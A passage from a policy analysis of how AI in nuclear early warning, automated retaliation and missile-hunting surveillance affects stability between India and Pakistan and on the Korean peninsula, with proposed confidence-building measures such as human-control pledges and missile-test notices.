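In 2019, two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider a dead hand of its own, partly because newer weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave leaders less time. A rebuttal in War on the Rocks called the idea "a recipe for disaster" that relied on an unrealistic view of the threat and the technology. By the same reasoning about time, Pakistan would have a far stronger case, since it may have five minutes where the United States has 30. The United States could also still retaliate from submarines if its president ran out of time.

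### Do automated threats work?

A government might also automate to frighten its enemies. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer would not factor that in unless someone programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automation to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses.

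Three experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, he had announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed his orders.

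| Participants | Expected chance that Russia would go nuclear if NATO acted | Support for NATO acting | Expected chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
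| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% either way | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of the others. The description of the automated threat also stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this line from the second experiment to make the test harder, which may be why the effect on support for NATO action was no longer statistically significant.

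Automation made the members of Parliament less willing to risk a Russian attack, even though they did not think it made one more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, since nobody can bargain with one, or may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for backing down. Because so few took part, each member read both versions, so another possible explanation is that some guessed what the researchers were looking for. The nine-point difference is equivalent to only ten or eleven of the 117 members.

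In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August 2026 article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and note that many people did not change their views. They think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, given the risks of malfunction and hacking. But they warn that the possible advantage could tempt a state that is losing a war or fears a decapitation strike.

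The findings are hard to transfer to Korea or South Asia. The British participants were deciding whether to defend an ally, whereas South Koreans and Indians would be thinking about a neighbour's missiles aimed at their own cities. The participants were also under no time pressure. Putin was using the threat to protect a conquest, while Kim would be threatening to retaliate for an attack on himself, which is easier to believe, so automation would add less credibility.

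The experiment also had intelligence agencies confirm that the system was on, which removed the main practical difficulty. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government could hardly prove this to an enemy, since it would not share its source code, and that it would have every reason to bluff. They think a claim might be more believable from an autocrat known to distrust his military, and might work even if the enemy were far from certain it was true.

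If so, the experiments support announcing an automatic system more than building one. North Korean law already calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under certain conditions, and the country could get much of the benefit without connecting a computer to any missile. But American and South Korean planners who took the claim seriously would want to be able to disable the system before it could fire, for example by jamming its communications or attacking its software. Trying to do so could itself meet the law's condition for a strike.

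## Does AI that finds hidden missiles matter more than AI that warns?

A leader who thinks that most of his weapons would survive an attack can risk waiting out a doubtful alarm. AI that finds hidden missiles could take away that confidence without affecting either side's early warning system, and could do so in peacetime, long before any alarm.

Small arsenals depend on concealment more than large ones do. Press (2023) explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that a disarming strike is normally very hard because nuclear weapons are easy to hide and each does so much damage that an attacker has to find nearly all of them. The United States and Russia can also rely on having many weapons. Pakistan and North Korea have far fewer, and a mobile launcher is a vehicle that a conventional bomb can destroy once an attacker finds it. According to SIPRI's 2025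 paper on military AI and escalation, large, varied arsenals are likely to stay relatively secure in the near term, but smaller ones, including India's, may become more vulnerable.

### How AI could help a search

Image recognition can search far more satellite and drone pictures than analysts have time to examine and pick out vehicles that resemble launchers. Sensor fusion can then check whether radar images, radio signals and other reports fit the same vehicle. At sea, the equivalent task is to separate a submarine's faint sound from background noise.

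Long observation may be more useful than any single picture. Press describes how the United States hunted Soviet submarines by learning their habits in peacetime and practising on their routine patrols, and he says that hunting mobile missiles works the same way. Machine learning suits this work because much of it involves finding patterns in long records.

But launchers are rare, so false alarms are as much of a problem as they are in missile warning. Suppose 20 launchers are hidden among 20,000 other trucks of similar size. A model that recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other trucks for launchers would flag 19 launchers and 200 ordinary trucks. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also had to flag a vehicle, the list would shrink to about 18 launchers and two ordinary trucks. This kind of sensor fusion would remove nearly all the false targets but miss two launchers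 instead of one, and missing even one may be unacceptable.

### The case for a new era of counterforce

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known pessimistic argument in a 2017 article, *The New Era of Counterforce*. States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hiding them or by hardening them, for example in concrete silos. According to an abstract published by King's College London, they argue that more accurate weapons have undercut hardening and a revolution in remote sensing has undercut concealment.

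Missiles have become more accurate. By Press's figures, two warheads from American Minuteman missiles had about a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985, and would have about a 96% chance today. Greater accuracy also lets conventional weapons destroy some targets that once required nuclear ones, which may make an attacker more willing to strike. India could attack Pakistani launchers with conventional missiles without breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and South Korea has only conventional missiles.

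The improvement in sensing is harder to quantify. Press points to drones that can watch a site continuously, a wider range of sensors, and AI that can pick out moving targets from background noise. He doesn't expect any one of these technologies to be transformative, and he thinks critics are wrong to test each sensor separately instead of as part of a system. This criticism is fair, but he also says that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can precisely measure the balance between hiders and hunters, which makes it hard for others to check his claim that the hunters are gaining. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a 2020 report from the American think tank FPRI, also describes a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

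Clary and Narang (2019), in *India's Counterforce Temptations*, apply a similar argument to South Asia. They think that India has been developing options to destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons, and that one motive is Pakistan's threat to use short-range nuclear weapons against invading Indian troops. India's official answer to that threat is massive retaliation. If India retaliated by destroying Pakistani cities, Pakistan could destroy Indian cities with its remaining missiles, so some Indian officials appear to be attracted to attacking those missiles instead.

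India has become better at looking for hidden missiles. In 2003 its best satellite images had a resolution of about six metres, which is almost useless for finding vehicles. By 2018 it had at least six satellites with a resolution of a metre or better, and Israeli drones that could reach nearly any part of Pakistan.

Even so, Clary and Narang give India only a "modest chance" of eliminating Pakistan's strategic nuclear force. If India destroyed 90% of it, perhaps five missiles would remain for Indian missile defences to stop. India's defence research organisation has claimed that its interceptors would hit 99.8% of the time, but Clary and Narang do not believe this. If the success rate were 80% per missile, India would have about a one-in-three chance of stopping all five. In a policy brief on the same research, they say that India is "far from" being able to carry out such a strike, but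 that just pursuing the ability creates an arms race and incentives to strike first.

Critics doubt that India has changed its strategy. South Asian Voices' *Resisting the Counterforce Temptation* argues that Indian governments and scientists have often pursued advanced weapons to prove that they can build them. In 1971, for example, political leaders planned a missile with a range of 8,000 km without consulting the armed forces. Missiles are also becoming more accurate worldwide, and a country would have to hold back its own technology to avoid suspicion. Clary and Narang answer that a country with a tight defence budget would be unlikely to buy such expensive systems without a strategic purpose.

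India's motive helps predict what it would do in a crisis, but it matters less to Pakistan's preparations, because a satellite built for prestige can still photograph a launcher. Clary and Narang cite Adil Sultan, an air commodore in Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, who wrote in 2018 that India's nuclear expansion "would compel its adversaries to take remedial measures". Akhtar has more recently raised concerns about AI-enabled surveillance. Pakistani officials do not fear every Indian advance equally, though. According to South Asian Voices, they remain confident that a Pakistani nuclear strike would get through India's missile defences.

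### Why hiding still works

Horowitz points out that after finding a launcher, an attacker still has to send its position to a weapon, and that the launcher may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. At 40 km per hour, a launcher would travel more than 3 km during a five-minute missile flight. The attacker therefore has to track it until impact, and do the same for every other launcher at once, across a country that is trying to hide them.

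Decoys and tunnels make the task harder. If a state mixed 20 launchers with 40 convincing decoys, and an attacker could hit only 30 targets at once, 10 launchers would survive on average even if no shot missed. Pakistan has also built large underground sites that could hold dozens of launchers or none. Clary and Narang think that India might have to use more warheads on these sites than it has available.

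The US-Israeli war on Iran that began in late February 2026 is the best recent test. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that US intelligence assessed roughly half of Iran's missile launchers to be intact after five weeks and American strikes on more than 12,300 targets. Their sources said that Iran had hidden launchers in tunnels and caves, and had managed to fire from mobile launchers and then move them. The Pentagon called the report "completely wrong". Israeli officials put the share of working launchers at 20% to 25%, but excluded launchers that strikes had buried or cut off, which the American figure may include.

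In May, Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites* cited a New York Times report that Iran had kept about 70% of its mobile launchers and regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. The two American assessments may differ because Iranian crews dug out launchers after April, or because they used different counting methods.

These figures come mostly from anonymous officials, and they do not show how much AI contributed to the search. Nuclear weapons could also destroy tunnels that conventional bombs only block. But two of the world's most capable militaries had largely free use of Iranian airspace, and even by the lowest estimate, a fifth of the launchers still worked after five weeks. A disarming nuclear strike would have to do much better in minutes or hours. The attackers and their own intelligence services also disagreed about how many launchers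 they had destroyed, so a future attacker would have little basis for assuming that none remained.

The oceans are probably harder still to search. Horowitz notes that underwater drones have limited power and struggle to communicate, and that watching even known chokepoints would take a very large number of sensors. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking that America's missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. In answer to sceptics, Press writes that during parts of the Cold War the United States was trailing all Soviet submarines, and that Soviet leaders often did not know how exposed they were.

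The Soviet and American examples reveal little about a small fleet. Pakistan's submarine-launched cruise missile has a stated range of 450 km, and Clary and Narang calculate that it could not reach any major Indian city from Pakistani waters. A submarine would have to leave Pakistan's coast, where India could concentrate its search. Pakistan has commissioned the first of eight Hangor-class submarines, but only a few would be on patrol at once, so losing one could matter a great deal.

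### The odds against 20 launchers

Destroying all of a state's launchers is hard. Suppose a hypothetical state has 20 launchers and an attacker finds and destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, 20(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*²⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
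|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

For a 90% chance of destroying all 20 launchers, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.5% against each. A state with 40 launchers would be much safer, because an attacker with a 90% success rate against each would have only about a 1.5% chance of destroying them all.

Better searching alone cannot produce such success rates. Suppose that the attacker has to find each launcher, track it until the weapon arrives and then destroy it, and that each step works 95% of the time. The attacker then destroys each launcher about 86% of the time, and the chance of destroying them all is about 5%. An AI system that found every launcher would raise that chance only to 13%, because tracking and destruction could still fail.

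The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. A new type of decoy that fools the attacker's model could protect every launcher at once, as could bad weather or a leak about the attack. A spy or a broken code could instead expose all of them. Launchers that have not yet left their base are also likely to share a fate. CSIS estimates that one undeclared North Korean base, Sinpung-dong, houses six to nine intercontinental missiles.

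Suppose that the attacker's search goes well four times in five, with a 98% chance of destroying each launcher, and badly one time in five, with a 58% chance. The average success rate is still 90%, and two launchers still survive on average. But the chance that none survives rises from 12% to 53%, while about eight survive when the search goes badly. Shared failures therefore raise the attacker's chance of complete success but make the outcome worse if the strike fails. The attacker may not know whether the search went well until the surviving missiles are fired in retaliation, and the defender cannot assume that the chance of losing every launcher is only 12%.

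### When fear is enough

A government doesn't know how many of its launchers would survive an attack. If it had 20 and the attacker's true success rate were 50%, it would keep ten on average. But if its leaders believed the rate was 95%, they would expect to keep only one and would prepare for that. Sethi quotes a 2018 RAND report suggesting that AI may be destabilising because it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty".

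Leaders who fear their missiles will be found may send launchers into the field early in a crisis, which in Pakistan would also mean assembling the warheads. They may also give the dispersed crews authority to launch, or adopt launch on warning. Each of these steps makes a mistaken launch more likely. So even if AI built to find missiles never locates a launcher, it can make the other side's warning errors more dangerous.

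38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) predicts that the Iran war will have some of these effects. It says North Korea will probably deploy more launchers and decoys. It also says North Korea may build more small bunkers and send missiles into the field during American military build-ups, a move that Washington or Seoul could see as escalation. 38 North wrote this in March, when the attackers were claiming to have destroyed hundreds of launchers. If North Korea's leaders believe the later estimates, they have more reason to trust their tunnels.

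Fear of losing hidden missiles can also lead to safer choices. Press recommends a mix of mobile and hardened forces, partly so that leaders don't have to treat every ambiguous sign as an attack. Adding launchers and tunnels doesn't require leaders to decide faster. Other precautions can create new vulnerabilities. Clary and Narang point out that if Pakistan deploys the multi-warhead Ababeel missile, one Indian warhead could destroy several Pakistani warheads on the same launcher.

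An attacker's overconfidence may be just as dangerous. In 2017 a former Indian defence imagery analyst wrote that "nothing can be hidden from satellite imagery", and Clary and Narang think some in India's intelligence and policy community may believe it. Horowitz warns that a military with too much faith in AI surveillance could take more risks in a crisis. An Indian leader who thought every launcher was visible might order a conventional strike he would otherwise consider too risky, and Pakistan would have to respond whether or not he was right.

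There is no public evidence that AI surveillance has led Pakistan or North Korea to delegate launch authority or adopt launch on warning. The danger that it will do so is a prediction. Both countries also have reasons other than AI to fear a first strike.

### Hitting the command system by mistake

A conventional attack can weaken a country's nuclear force by mistake if its conventional and nuclear forces share radars, communications or headquarters. Specialists call this sharing entanglement, and it is one of the dangers of an allied air campaign over North Korea.

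AI could make unintended attacks on nuclear communications more likely, because a picture shows what a vehicle looks like but not everything it does. A model might correctly identify a communications truck, and an officer might approve it as a target without knowing that it also relays nuclear orders. If software proposes targets faster than officers can investigate them, they are less likely to find out. More accurate recognition would not solve the problem, since the label "communications truck" would already be correct.

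Pakistan's geography adds to the danger. The headquarters of its three armed services, its joint staff and the Strategic Plans Division are all within 150 km of the Indian border, according to Clary and Narang. India struck the nearby Nur Khan air base in 2025, though there is no public evidence that AI chose the target.

The war in Ukraine is somewhat reassuring, but less so for Pakistan and North Korea. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its 2024 doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Russia has other radars and could retaliate from submarines, whereas Pakistan or North Korea might have no second radar covering the same approach and much less confidence that its missiles would survive.

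### South Asia and Korea

In South Asia, there is better evidence for the danger from finding hidden missiles than for the danger from AI in early warning. India's sensors and precision weapons have improved greatly, and Pakistan has been building tunnels, developing submarine weapons and planning for more than one warhead per missile. Nobody has confirmed that either country uses AI to warn of a nuclear attack. However, Clary and Narang's argument is mainly about satellites, drones and accurate missiles, and it is unclear how much machine learning has added to them. The most likely harm is that Pakistan assembles and disperses its weapons too early in a crisis. An Indian attempt to destroy them all is much less likely, because even a very good search would probably miss several.

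South Korea's Kill Chain plan makes the search for North Korean launchers official policy. But a deliberate or accidental attack on the North's command system is probably the greater danger. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* warns that a sustained conventional air campaign could rapidly cross North Korea's nuclear threshold. Iran's supreme leader died in the first five weeks of the war, while half of the country's launchers survived, by the American estimate. Kim Jong Un may conclude that he is harder to hide than his missiles. His nuclear law calls for a strike if an attack endangers the command system, even if every launcher is still safe.

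## Which confidence-building measures could work?

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, something similar had apparently happened only once before between nuclear-armed states, when a Soviet missile strayed into China in 1986. India and Pakistan already had several confidence-building measures, steps such as hotlines and test notices that lower the risk of war by misunderstanding, so the accident is a good test of such measures.

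### What India and Pakistan have agreed

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They exchange lists of the covered sites every January, including in January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025. A 1991 accord requires notice of major military exercises and limits where they can take place, according to South Asian Voices.

In a memorandum signed at Lahore in 1999, nine months after their nuclear tests, India and Pakistan agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to nuclear war. They also promised notice of ballistic missile tests, and a 2005 agreement settled the details. Each side must give at least three days' notice of the five-day period in which it plans a test, and say which air and sea areas the test will affect. The missile must stay at least 40 km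 from the border in flight and land at least 75 km from it. A 2007 agreement requires immediate notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons. In 2017 the two governments extended it for five years, so it needed another extension in February 2022 to stay in force.

India and Pakistan also have several hotlines. The most prominent connects their directors general of military operations, who run each army's day-to-day operations. Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) recounts that the two directors general used it to renew a ceasefire in February 2021 and promised to use it for "any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". On 10 May 2025 Pakistan's director general called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing.

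### The missile at Mian Channu

Most of the published timings for the 2022 accident come from Pakistan's military, which announced them the next day. The Federation of American Scientists combined them with press reports and other official statements.

| Pakistani time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 18:43:43 | Pakistan's air force detects a fast object near Sirsa, 104 km inside India, flying south-west |
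| 70 to 80 km later | The object turns north-west, towards Pakistan |
| 18:46:45 | It crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | It crashes near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but hurting nobody |
| Following hours | Pakistan stops all flights for nearly six hours and reportedly puts air bases and strike aircraft on high alert |
| 10 March | Pakistani officers hold a press conference, still without an explanation from India |
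| 11 March | India's defence ministry admits to the launch |
| 14 March, 13:00 | The bases reportedly come off alert |

These figures are less exact than they look. Pakistan said that the missile flew 124 km through its airspace. Covering that distance in 224 seconds requires an average speed of about 550 metres per second. The Wire's *India Needs to Come Clean on Accidental Firing of Missile* mentions an altitude of 40,000 feet (about 12 km), where that is less than twice the speed of sound, yet Pakistan reported 2.5 to 3 times. The missile may have slowed as it descended.

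India and Pakistan also disagree about where the missile was launched. Indian officials say it was near Ambala, nearly 175 km from the place near Sirsa where Pakistan says it first detected the missile. The Federation of American Scientists finds the Indian account more likely because India has a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. If that account is right, the missile had probably been flying for more than three minutes before Pakistan detected it. This missile flew high, and one flying close to the ground would have given less warning.

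India first blamed a "technical malfunction", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes that a court of inquiry then found that three officers had not followed standard procedures, and that the air force dismissed them. The air force later told the Delhi High Court that the crew knew the missile's combat connectors were still plugged into a junction box but failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing. One of the dismissed officers denies that he could have prevented the launch, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). India also had a commercial reason to prefer human error as the explanation, because it had sold BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million six weeks earlier. Some Pakistani analysts, such as Kazmi, do not accept that the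 launch was an accident.

India's silence probably lasted until 11 March. Bloomberg News reported in *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), citing people familiar with the matter, that Indian air force officials shut down their missile systems to prevent more launches but did not use the hotline. A retired Indian air marshal told The Wire that he thought India had used the hotline soon after the mishap, but The Wire could not confirm this. CASS, a Pakistani institute for aerospace studies, objects that no official Indian statement mentions such a call.

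Bloomberg News's sources also said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India, but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was amiss. The account is anonymous, and officials might have wanted to look both resolute and restrained. Still, there were good reasons to doubt that India had attacked. Only one missile had landed, it had not come down near an important target, and the 2021 ceasefire was holding. The Stimson Center notes that Pakistan was preoccupied with its Afghan border and India with its Chinese one.

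Pakistani officers said they had not tried to shoot the missile down because their peacetime procedures differ from wartime ones. They may also have been unable to, since analysts cited by The Wire thought Pakistan's new Chinese-made air defence system could stop a cruise missile only within about 25 km.

Better software would hardly have helped Pakistan that evening, because its radar had correctly detected an incoming missile. A well-trained model might have identified it as a BrahMos with high confidence, but the officer reading the screen would still have needed India to tell him that the launch was an accident.

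### A promise to call, and no call

Most of the existing agreements between India and Pakistan did not apply to the accidental BrahMos launch. The 2005 agreement requires three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, so it does not cover cruise missiles or accidental launches. The 2007 agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that BrahMos can carry one.

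The Lahore memorandum best fits the BrahMos misfire. Its drafters surely had in mind incidents that could start a war between two nuclear-armed states, and in March 2023 a government lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. That statement weakens any argument by India that it had no duty to call because an unarmed conventional missile created no risk of nuclear war.

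India had a hotline and had made a general promise to use it, but may have lacked an officer who was both required and allowed to call before the government had decided what to admit. India could partly fix this by changing its standing orders, without negotiation.

The accident produced no new agreement. India dismissed the officers and promised to review its procedures, but the Stimson Center argues that agreeing to a joint remedy would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism. India had kept its dealings with Pakistan to a minimum since 2019, and could call the misfire an isolated event.

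The calm of March 2022 also made it easier for Pakistan to believe that the Indian missile had been fired by mistake. In a crisis, Indian officials would have to do much of that persuading over a hotline. If the same missile had flown on 9 May 2025, when India was deliberately firing cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistani officers would have had little reason to treat it as a mistake, and not much more reason to believe an Indian general who told them it was one.

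### What remains in Korea

North and South Korea have fewer existing measures to build on. Their military agreement of September 2018 stopped large exercises and set up no-fly zones near the border. In November 2023, after the North put a reconnaissance satellite into orbit, South Korea suspended the no-fly rules and the North abandoned the whole agreement. South Korea suspended the rest in June 2024. Its president, Lee Jae-myung, promised in August 2025 to restore the agreement step by step, but he can restore only South Korea's commitments.

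The no-fly zones kept aircraft away from the border, which made it less likely that a stray plane or drone would start a fight. But they also reduced what South Korean aircraft could see, and South Korea's Kill Chain depends on detecting launchers early. Any agreement that limits surveillance in Korea will have the same drawback.

North Korea stopped answering the inter-Korean hotlines in April 2023. It has continued to use a separate line to the US-led United Nations Command at Panmunjom, for example to announce construction work at the border in October 2024. If a South Korean missile strayed north, that line might be the quickest official way to explain the accident to North Korea. A ballistic missile would reach Pyongyang in about 200 seconds, so the explanation would almost certainly come after the explosion. It could still matter, because North Korea's law calls for nuclear retaliation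 if an attack endangers its command system, and officers may need time to work out whether the system is in danger.

### A pledge of human control

Diplomats have worked more on human control over nuclear weapons than on any other measure involving AI. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes this statement and a broader British and French one covering "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision. An early warning system informs the decision, so it falls under the British and French wording but arguably not the American and Chinese wording.

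In the resolution, the Assembly goes further, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole and urging governments to publish policies that put this into practice. It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reports that North Korea voted against it and that India and Pakistan abstained.

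The United States, Britain and France also voted no, although all three had already pledged human control in their own words. They may have objected to a demand that covers every part of their command systems. India and Pakistan could also argue that the request to publish policies does not apply to them, because it is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States". The Non-Proliferation Treaty reserves that term for five countries, and neither India nor Pakistan is among them.

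Votes on related resolutions show how the three states differ. The table uses the UN's record for 2025 and, for the two earlier years, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* and *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (both 2024). These sources list only the states that opposed or abstained, so a country they don't list either voted in favour or did not vote.

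| General Assembly resolution | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI in general, 2025 | In favour or absent | In favour or absent | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Against | In favour or absent | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Abstained | In favour or absent | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | In favour or absent | In favour or absent | Against |

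India's opposition to United Nations texts on autonomous weapons has softened, though the text was different each year. Khan writes that India still resists categorical bans and prefers flexible, non-binding norms, while Pakistan has been among the more vocal supporters of a binding treaty. North Korea has become more hostile. In 2024, only North Korea and Russia opposed the general text on military AI in committee, according to United Nations records.

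A series of summits on responsible military AI has also made slow progress. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a document supporting human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

In June 2026 the UN held its first meeting devoted to military AI, in Geneva. The United States stayed away, Russia opposed any binding measures, and the participants mostly agreed to keep talking, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons also ended in November with no firm commitment to restrain them. On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear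 weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons, but all nine had boycotted the conference, according to Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

A joint pledge by India and Pakistan not to let machines decide on nuclear use still looks achievable. Khan proposes one and points out that neither country has shown any support for letting machines make that decision. The pledge would not require them to reveal secrets or give up anything they are known to want. Its main value would be to rule out an automatic launch system before anyone starts to build one.

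Such a pledge may change little, however. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds broad agreement on keeping human control but no clear definition of which actions it must cover. Nobody can inspect a rival's launch software, and even if they could, its owner could alter it the next day. A government can also keep the pledge while software supplies most of what its leaders know. Biden's pledge, for example, is compatible with a March 2026 statement by the head of the US command responsible for nuclear forces, who described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to its mission (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026).

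India and Pakistan could make their pledge more useful by adding specific commitments. For instance, each country could promise that it would never rely on a single sensor or program to tell its leaders that an attack was confirmed. The other side still couldn't verify this, but the country's own officers and engineers could cite the promise if someone proposed dropping the second check.

North Korea would be harder to persuade, even though it could probably sign a pledge without breaking its law on "automatic" retaliation. Kim gets some deterrence from leaving his enemies unsure, and he would lose that deterrence if he made a clear pledge.

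### Notices for cruise missiles

The most obvious response to the accident is to extend the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles. South Asian Voices published a more ambitious proposal in about 2017. India, Pakistan, China, Russia and the United States would give 72 hours' notice of ballistic and cruise missile tests. They would fire only one missile in each notified period and would initially keep flight paths and impact areas 100 km from one another's land borders. The proposal builds on existing arrangements. Russia and the United States have agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of larger ballistic missile launches, and Russia and China notify each other of longer-range launches towards their shared border.

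Compliance would be fairly easy to check, since a radar or satellite may detect an unannounced test. However, low-flying cruise missiles are hard to spot, and South Asian Voices described India's means of detecting launches as limited and Pakistan's as nonexistent. The notices would reveal little, because governments usually warn pilots before a missile test, so much of the information about its time and place is already public.

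Notices would prevent one side from mistaking a test for an attack, but they would not have prevented the alarm over the accidental launch of March 2022. They could also make an accident more frightening. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring where a missile is heading, that a country tests 20 missiles a year, fires one by accident every 20 years, and has a 1% chance of attacking each year. Without notices, a launch has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an attack. If the country announces every test, an unannounced launch can only be an accident or an attack, and the chance that it is an attack rises to 1 in 6. Notices therefore work best alongside a quick way to report accidents.

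According to the Stimson Center, India objects to a notification agreement covering cruise missiles because it presents its own as conventional, and the agreement would put them on a par with ballistic missiles. Pakistan sees cruise missiles differently because it has nuclear-capable ones. Drafting the agreement around flight safety, with a clause stating that a notice implies nothing about the warhead, might meet India's legal objection, but it wouldn't remove the political objection to signing anything with Pakistan.

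India has generally rejected bilateral arms control with Pakistan because its forces must also deter China. Its vote at the UN in November 2026 suggests that this objection remains strong. A committee approved Pakistan and Belarus's draft on regional control of conventional arms by 180 votes to 2, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). Only India and Israel voted against it. Mishra's *India, Israel vote against Pak-backed UN resolution* (2026) reports India's position that arms control is a global issue.

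Including China would answer this, but China has reasons to refuse. According to South Asian Voices, Chinese policymakers do not recognise India as an equal nuclear rival and rely on ambiguity to protect their forces. A cruise missile agreement between India and Pakistan alone is therefore unlikely soon, and one that includes China is less likely still. Either country could still start giving notice on its own and invite the other to do the same.

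### Incidents with drones and automated defences

Khan proposes a dedicated channel for incidents involving drones. Existing hotlines rely on people having had time to work out what happened, but a future incident may involve a drone swarm, a false radar track or a program that gives a wrong result with high confidence. Officers on the two sides would use the channel to find out which systems had fired, what they had misidentified and whether anyone had faked a signal.

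India's military did not use its existing hotline when one of its missiles went astray in 2022, and it might not use a new one either, since the hardest part of the call would still be admitting a mistake to an enemy. But a narrower channel between duty officers in air defence centres could be easier to use. An officer who tells his counterpart "that drone is ours and we have lost control of it" is making a technical report, while the same message between two senior generals is closer to diplomacy. Routine test calls would show whether the line worked and get the officers used to speaking to each other. The American and Soviet navies signed a similarly practical agreement in 1972 to reduce dangerous encounters at sea, even though their governments disagreed about much else.

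A call can be useful even if it arrives after impact. Suppose an Indian launch crew had reported its mistake within two minutes, and the news had taken another five to reach Pakistan's air defence centre. The missile would just have landed, by Pakistan's timings. But if Bloomberg News is right, Pakistani officers were then considering a strike of their own, and they would have had India's explanation while they decided.

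An officer who explains over the channel that a fake signal fooled his radar tells the enemy how to fool it again. He would probably say only that the system had made an error, which is enough to prevent retaliation if the other side believes him. It may not believe him during a war, since a real attacker would also say that his drones had malfunctioned.

A state could adopt Khan's related "pause-and-verify" rule without an agreement with its rival. If an alert is ambiguous, an automated air defence system would need a second confirmation before it could engage a wider set of targets. Commanders will worry that an enemy could exploit the pause, and they may be right in a large attack. However, as Khan describes it, the rule applies when a system is about to expand its targets, so a battery could presumably still fire at a missile already heading for it. The rival would gain nothing from knowing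 about the rule, and might be reassured.

### Leaving command networks alone

A cyberattack on a nuclear command system could convince a government that it was about to lose the ability to retaliate. Khan suggests an informal understanding that neither India nor Pakistan will use cyber operations against equipment connected to nuclear command. She worries especially about operations that corrupt warning data or create false signals. Machine learning models may be particularly vulnerable to such operations because tampered data can mislead them.

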